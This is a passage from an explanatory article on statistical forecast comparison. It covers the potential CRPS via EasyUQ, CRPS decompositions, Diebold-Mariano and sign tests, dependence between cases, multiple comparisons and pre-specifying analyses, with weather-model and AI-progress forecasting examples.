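With only two cases, a forecaster who guesses at random has a 50% chance of putting the outcomes in the right order. EasyUQ then gives each outcome a probability of 100%, and the potential CRPS is zero. If the order is wrong, it pools the two cases and the score is the worst possible one, $\text{PC}_0$. A useless forecaster therefore has an expected skill of 50%. For $n$ cases in random order, without ties, the expected skill is

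$$\frac{H_n-1}{n-1}, \qquad H_n = 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

This is 21% for ten cases, 4% for a hundred and under 1% for 730, which is roughly the number of cases at each location in the WeatherBench 2 comparison. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the measure for samples of a few hundred to a few thousand, but it would be nearly useless for P, Q and R.

Informative forecasts can benefit even more, because when they put the outcomes nearly in order, EasyUQ pools only small groups of cases and its distributions nearly reproduce the outcomes. Biegert and colleagues measured the effect for Pangu-Weather and the high-resolution model by fitting EasyUQ on 2018 and 2019 and scoring it on 2020. For unusually high or low pressure one day ahead, the scores were about six times as high as when EasyUQ was fitted to the 2020 cases themselves. Both models' scores rose by similar amounts, and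 the ranking stayed largely the same. The potential CRPS may therefore still be useful for comparing point forecasts with each other, even when it is far too low as an estimate of real performance.

Part of that gap arises because EasyUQ assigns probability only to outcomes in the data used to fit it, so a new record gets zero probability. When Biegert and colleagues tried to score record-breaking weather with distributions fitted on earlier years, both models got identical scores.

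Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* that, on new data, EasyUQ's PIT values (the forecast probabilities of values at or below the outcome) cluster at simple fractions such as ½, ⅓ and ¼ instead of spreading evenly. Each value is an average of zeros and ones over a pool of cases, like the thirds and halves in the baker's table. Earlier studies probably missed the clusters because they used histograms with few bars. Smoothing the distributions removes the clusters but makes the calibration worse in other ways. It hardly changes the CRPS (0.4397 before and 0.4395 after for wind speed), so this fault matters more for checking calibration than for ranking methods by that score.

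### A perfect score for a bad forecast

If the baker had forecast 1, 2, 3 and 4 loaves for outcomes of 120, 180, 210 and 260, the potential CRPS would have been zero, because a perfect score requires only that the forecasts put the outcomes in the right order. Forecasts that were always 100 loaves too high would also score zero.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the forecasts will be used. A weather service routinely corrects bias, so it may find a model with a large but constant bias more valuable than an unbiased model that ranks the days badly. But a baker who bakes the number she receives will have 100 loaves left over every Saturday. For this reason, Gneiting and colleagues describe the measure as one of potential performance. An analyst who uses it should also report the bias and MAE of the original forecasts.

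EasyUQ can correct forecasts that are on the wrong scale, but not forecasts that move in the opposite direction to the outcome. If Q's forecasts were high whenever the outcome was low, a user who noticed could reverse them and do very well, but the forecasts' potential CRPS would be the worst possible.

### Should the probabilistic method be refitted too?

P's distributions were set before the outcomes were known. If the analyst fits Q's distributions to those same outcomes and leaves P's unchanged, Q has an unfair advantage. Fitting Q's distributions to other cases removes most of that advantage, but Q's forecasts are still corrected for past bias, while P's are not.

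In the ten-case example, the analyst can treat the methods equally by ignoring P's intervals and building new ones around its centres with the rule used for Q and R. The table gives the average interval scores.

| Intervals | All ten cases | Cases 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| P's own | 29.6 | 15.1 |
| Built from P's errors | 49.6 | 16.9 |
| Built from Q's errors | 77.6 | 12.9 |
| Built from R's errors | 95.6 | 28.9 |

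P leads Q by 48.0 with its own intervals and by 28.0 with the new ones. The 28.0 reflects the difference in quality between the two sets of point forecasts, and the other 20.0 comes from P's own estimates of the uncertainty in each case.

Refitting P's whole distributions is also possible. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, apply isotonic distributional regression to forecasts that are already distributions and use the result to split the average CRPS into three parts:

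$$\text{CRPS} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is the amount by which refitting lowers the score. Uncertainty equals $\text{PC}_0$, which is the same for every method. Discrimination measures how far the refitted forecasts improve on $\text{PC}_0$. P's score minus its miscalibration is the natural counterpart of Q's potential CRPS, since both leave out errors that recalibration could correct.

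But the refit can inflate P's performance more than Q's. Q's forecasts are single numbers, so they can always be put in order, but this may not be possible for two distributions. P's distribution for case 10 is much wider than its others and crosses all of them, so a strict refit would treat the case as unrelated to the other nine. It could then put all the probability on the actual outcome, 160, and reduce P's score in its worst case from 27.6 to zero. With so few cases, the analyst should not refit P's distributions this way.

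With enough data, the right comparison depends on the decision. Someone choosing between P as delivered and Q with a simple statistical correction should leave P's distributions unchanged and fit Q's on earlier cases. Someone who would correct either method before using it should fit both on earlier cases. The rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt show that this choice can change which method scores better. One day ahead, the single high-resolution forecast with EasyUQ scored better than the raw ensemble. Walz and colleagues attribute this largely to scoring forecasts for a grid against measurements from one weather station, a mismatch that EasyUQ could correct for but that remained in the raw ensemble. In an earlier study, three of the same researchers had applied isotonic distributional regression to the ensemble as well, and the corrected ensemble scored better than both.

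## How sure can one be that one method is better?

P has a lower RMSE than Q over the ten cases, but ten other cases might have put Q ahead. One of two methods will almost always have the lower error in a given sample, even if they are equally good in the long run. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, imagines comparing inflation forecasts from a survey with forecasts from bond prices, and finding mean squared errors of 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for bond prices. One can't tell whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky" without knowing how much the gap would vary from sample to sample.

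### Taking the difference in each case

P and Q forecast the same cases, so the analyst can subtract one method's loss (its squared error, for example) from the other's in every case:

$$d_i = L(e_i^{Q}) - L(e_i^{P})$$

A positive difference favours P. For squared error, the ten differences are −9, −20, −20, −16, −24, −9, −39, −27, 11 and 3,300. Their mean is 314.7 and their standard deviation is 1,049. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of about 332, which is roughly how much the mean of ten differences would typically differ from its long-run value. The ratio of the mean to its standard error, $t$, is 0.95. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a $t$ at least that far from zero, called the p-value, would be about 37%. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%.

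Pairing the cases reduces the standard error because a hard case tends to increase both methods' errors, and subtracting one squared error from the other removes the part they share. If the analyst had treated P's and Q's squared errors as two unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 513.

$t$ is close to 1 because one difference is much larger than the rest, which raises the mean and the standard error together. If Q's error in case 10 had been 7,000 instead of 70, the mean difference would have been about 4.9 million and $t$ would have been 1.00. With ten cases, $t$ has to exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level, so one large error can't produce a significant result on its own, whatever its size.

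The result also doesn't show that P and Q are equally good, because a 95% confidence interval for the long-run difference runs from about −436 to 1,065, which includes large advantages for both. The same is true of a recent contest between people and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2, so the data are compatible with either side being ahead by 6 points. In early 2025 the professionals had led by a statistically significant 17.7 points. The gap has clearly shrunk, but this season alone isn't enough to tell whether it has closed.

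### The Diebold-Mariano test

The calculation for P and Q treats the ten differences as independent. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, dropped that requirement. Their test works with almost any loss function, and the forecast errors can be biased, non-normal and correlated over time. In the version that Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, write out, the statistic is

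$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{M}\frac{M-l}{M}\,\hat\gamma_l$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_l$ is the covariance between differences $l$ periods apart. The analyst chooses the cut-off $M$, and the weights shrink towards zero as $l$ approaches $M$. In large samples, values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Without the covariances, the statistic for P and Q is 1.00, and the usual small-sample adjustment brings it back to 0.95.

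Successive differences are often correlated because the forecasts overlap. If a baker forecasts demand three days ahead every day, a street festival announced on Wednesday morning can cause errors in her forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, because she made all three before she knew about it. Even ideal forecasts made $k$ days ahead can have errors that are correlated up to $k-1$ days apart.

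Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, warn that the correction can be large even if the correlation is weak, because the covariances add up. Suppose neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.2, those two apart 0.04, and so on. The variance of the mean is then 1.5 times what it would be for independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the variance is three times as large, and 300 forecasts provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. Diebold and Lopez also describe a way to avoid estimating covariances. The baker can split her record into three series, each containing every third day, and test each series at a third of the 5% level. This makes her less likely to detect a real difference.

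The test assumes that the mean, variance and correlations of the differences stay the same over time. Diebold says this is never exactly true and recommends plotting the differences to check whether it is a reasonable approximation. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu study what happens if the mean difference changes, for instance because P is better in some years and Q in others. These changes inflate the estimated variance, so the test almost never produces a false winner in large samples, but it can miss a real one.

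Very persistent differences are worse. Coroneo and Iacone show that as the dependence grows, the test first loses power and then starts rejecting equal accuracy when it is true. They point out that a naive benchmark that never changes, such as a forecast of 2% inflation every year, can be wrong in the same direction for years, which makes the differences highly persistent. Showing that a good forecast beats a bad benchmark can therefore be harder than showing that it beats a decent one. In their example, a simple statistical model predicted euro area inflation more accurately than a constant 2% at short horizons, but the test did not find the difference significant.

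### Testing how often a method is nearer

Q is nearer the outcome in eight of the ten cases. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each method had an even chance of being nearer each time. The probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 56 in 1,024. P could equally have been the method with eight or more wins, so the p-value is twice that, or 0.11.

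The mean difference in squared error favours P and the number of wins favours Q, but neither result is significant. The two might still disagree with more data. With 50 cases in the same proportions, five of them like case 10, $t$ would be 2.2 in P's favour, and Q would have 40 wins, with a p-value below 0.0001. Both results would then be significant and could be right.

The sign test's null hypothesis (the claim being tested) is that the median of the differences is zero. Diebold and Lopez note that this is not the same as equal median losses. In the earlier three-case cycle, A and B both had a median absolute error of 2, yet A was nearer in two of the three cases. They also discuss the signed-rank test, which weights each difference by the rank of its size. For P and Q it gives a p-value of about 0.15, again in Q's favour. But it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically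 around zero if the methods are equally good, and nine small differences and one of 3,300 hardly look symmetric.

With ten cases, the sign test has little power. A method must be closer to the outcome in at least nine of them for the result to be significant at the 5% level, and a method that is closer 80% of the time in the long run would win that many in only 38% of samples. With 20 cases, 16 wins would be significant (p = 0.012).

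Gilleland, Muñoz-Esparza and Turner (2023), in *Competing Forecast Verification*, recommend testing how often a weather model is better alongside the usual tests of average error. They use the power-divergence statistic, a formula that includes several familiar tests as special cases:

$$\frac{2n}{\lambda(\lambda+1)}\sum_{j}\hat p_j\left[\left(\frac{\hat p_j}{q_j}\right)^{\lambda}-1\right]$$

For two models, $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the shares of cases each won, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are both one half. The analyst chooses $\lambda$. In large samples, every choice of $\lambda$ gives about the same value, which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution. Ten cases are too few for that, as the results for Q's eight wins show.

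| $\lambda$ | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.63 | 0.018 |
| 0 (limit) | 3.86 | 0.050 |
| 2/3 | 3.65 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 4.93 | 0.026 |

All these p-values are well below the sign test's exact p-value of 0.11, and an analyst could get a "significant" result by picking the right $\lambda$. The exact test is better for small samples.

The main finding of Gilleland, Muñoz-Esparza and Turner is that the two-category test remained reasonably reliable in simulations even when errors were strongly correlated over time. This may be partly because the signs of the differences are less correlated than the differences themselves. If two normally distributed differences have a correlation of 0.5, their signs have a correlation of only one third. The test must still become unreliable at some point, though. If each method stays ahead for 20 cases at a time, 100 cases provide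 about five independent comparisons.

*Comparative Forecast Verification* (2023), the three researchers' conference talk on the work, applies the test to two forecasts of air turbulence, one from a simple regression and the other from machine learning, with moderate and severe turbulence tested separately. One category showed no sign of a difference (a p-value of 0.56), while the other had a p-value below 0.005. In both, the p-value was the same to two decimals for ten values of $\lambda$. The talk also compares versions 3 and 4 of the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, an American short-range weather model, on temperature and wind speed 12 hours ahead. With $\lambda=2/3$, one version was nearer significantly more often at every hour tested for one of the variables, and at every hour except 9 and 12 UTC for the other. But for one variable, the test did not detect the difference when $\lambda$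 was large and negative, so the choice of $\lambda$ can matter outside tiny samples too.

### Reversing the signs in blocks

Another approach is to simulate the null hypothesis that the two methods are equally good. If they are, swapping their scores in some of the cases should not systematically change the mean difference in score. The analyst can reverse the signs of the differences at random many times and see how often the resulting mean is at least as large as the observed one.

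For P and Q there are 1,024 ways to assign the signs, and 509 of them favour P at least as much as the actual result does. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.50, which is weaker evidence for P than the $t$ test's 0.18. Whether an assignment favours P this much depends almost entirely on the sign of case 10, which is in P's favour in half of the assignments.

Reversing signs one at a time would break up the dependence between successive forecasts, so Gneiting and colleagues reverse whole blocks when they compare weather models on the potential CRPS, the score each model gets after statistical correction. The models run twice a day, so forecasts made $k$ days ahead may be dependent if they are fewer than $2k$ runs apart. The researchers cut the 732 score differences for 2020 into blocks of length $2k$, give each block a random sign, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the rank of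 the actual difference among the simulated ones, divided by 1,000. There are 366 blocks one day ahead but only about 37 ten days ahead, so a year of forecasts provides much less evidence at the longer range.

Gneiting and colleagues ran the test at each of 29,040 points on a global grid. For pressure and wind speed, the p-values supported ranking GraphCast first, Pangu-Weather second and the physics-based model third. For temperature, at many points, the differences between the physics-based model and the two neural networks were not significant. Even if the models were equally good everywhere, about 1,450 points would have p-values below 0.05, so the paper sensibly shows the whole spread of p-values instead of counting the significant ones. Neighbouring points also have similar weather, so one model can score better at thousands of them by chance.

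### When many cases share a cause

Cases can depend on one another without being successive. Suppose every pair of differences has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

so $n$ cases are worth only $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent ones.

| Cases | Worth, if $\rho=0.1$ | Worth, if $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
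| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between cases, going from 100 cases to 1,000 adds almost no precision. With 100 cases, ignoring the correlation would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

Forecasts of AI progress probably have this problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Todd blames many of his misses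 on one uncertainty in early 2025, which was whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends.

A method based on the fast trend would have beaten Todd on both benchmarks. These wins would not be independent evidence that the method is better, because both would have come largely from one correct assumption about the pace of progress. If progress had slowed, the same method could have lost on both.

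The dependence is only partial. Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and his revenue forecast may turn out too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found errors in both directions in a survey of 421 people. The median forecast was too high for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems (88% forecast, 81% actual), and too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual). But Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

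Having many forecasters does not make up for having few questions. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later, and found no significant difference in accuracy on five benchmarks (p = 0.39). Even a very small p-value would have been evidence only about these five questions in 2025, because everyone answered the same ones. Similarly, 58% of 111 respondents' 80% intervals for AI revenue contained the true figure, but all 111 intervals were for the same outcome.

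### Picking the best of many

Each extra comparison adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real difference. Three methods make three pairs, so comparing each pair on five measures gives 15 results. If there were no real differences and the results were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 54%. The measures all use the same errors, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests and ten cases, a method would have to be nearer the outcome in all ten to pass the sign test.

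An analyst can also begin with a single test of all the methods. Diebold and Lopez describe one such test by Stekler, which ranks the methods in each case and adds up the ranks. If the nearest method gets rank 1 and the furthest gets rank 3, the totals over the ten cases are 17 for Q, 20 for R and 23 for P. The Friedman test, a standard test on such ranks, gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the ranks alone give no good reason to prefer any of the three.

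When a tournament has hundreds of entrants, the winner may not be one of the better forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for 100 events, and the contestant with the lowest total squared error won. The contestants' typical errors in estimating the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 0.3. The more accurate of two contestants usually beat the other, about 75% of the time if their typical errors differed by 0.05. But the tournament's winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

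Aldous explains this with a simpler case where every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, so about 15 in a hundred such people will beat the perfect forecaster. The best forecasters give nearly identical answers and get nearly identical scores, while the scores of less accurate forecasters vary more, and some of them beat the best by luck.

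The paradox depends on the field including near-perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 0.15 and 0.45, better forecasters were again more likely to win, although the winners were less concentrated among the very best than one might expect. As he acknowledges, his contestants also make independent errors, whereas real ones rely on much the same evidence and tend to be wrong together. The simulations are therefore unreliable for estimating how often a real winner is mediocre, but they show that first place in a large field is weaker evidence than a win over one rival chosen beforehand. The remedy is to test the winner again on cases that were not used to select it.

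### What to fix before the outcomes are known

A p-value is valid only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose an analyst notices that case 10 is unusual, drops it and repeats the $t$ test on squared error. The $t$ statistic is now −3.65, in Q's favour, with a p-value below 0.01. If the analyst had decided in advance to study only ordinary cases, and had defined them by something known beforehand, this would be fairly strong evidence that Q is better in such cases. But the analyst dropped the case after seeing the data, so this is one of several analyses that could have produced a winner, and the p-value doesn't account for the others.

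The plan should therefore name the main comparison, such as P against Q, the error measure, and the number that will represent P's distribution. It should also say which cases count, how to treat ties and suspected data errors, and how to allow for dependence, including the cut-off $M$ or the block length. The analyst can still report other measures, as long as readers know which one was meant to decide the comparison. It also helps to state how large a difference would matter in practice, because with enough cases even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

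The plan should also set the number of cases, because an analyst who tests repeatedly as outcomes arrive, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will declare too many winners. Testing at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. *Point predictions and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2025) lists the Diebold-Mariano test along with newer sequential methods that let the analyst test as often as they like. Coroneo and Iacone consider the sequential methods promising because they need no assumptions about dependence, but point out that they require the differences in loss to have a known limit. Squared errors in sales or waiting times have no such limit, so for a comparison like P against Q it is usually simpler to choose the number of cases in advance and test only once all the outcomes are in.
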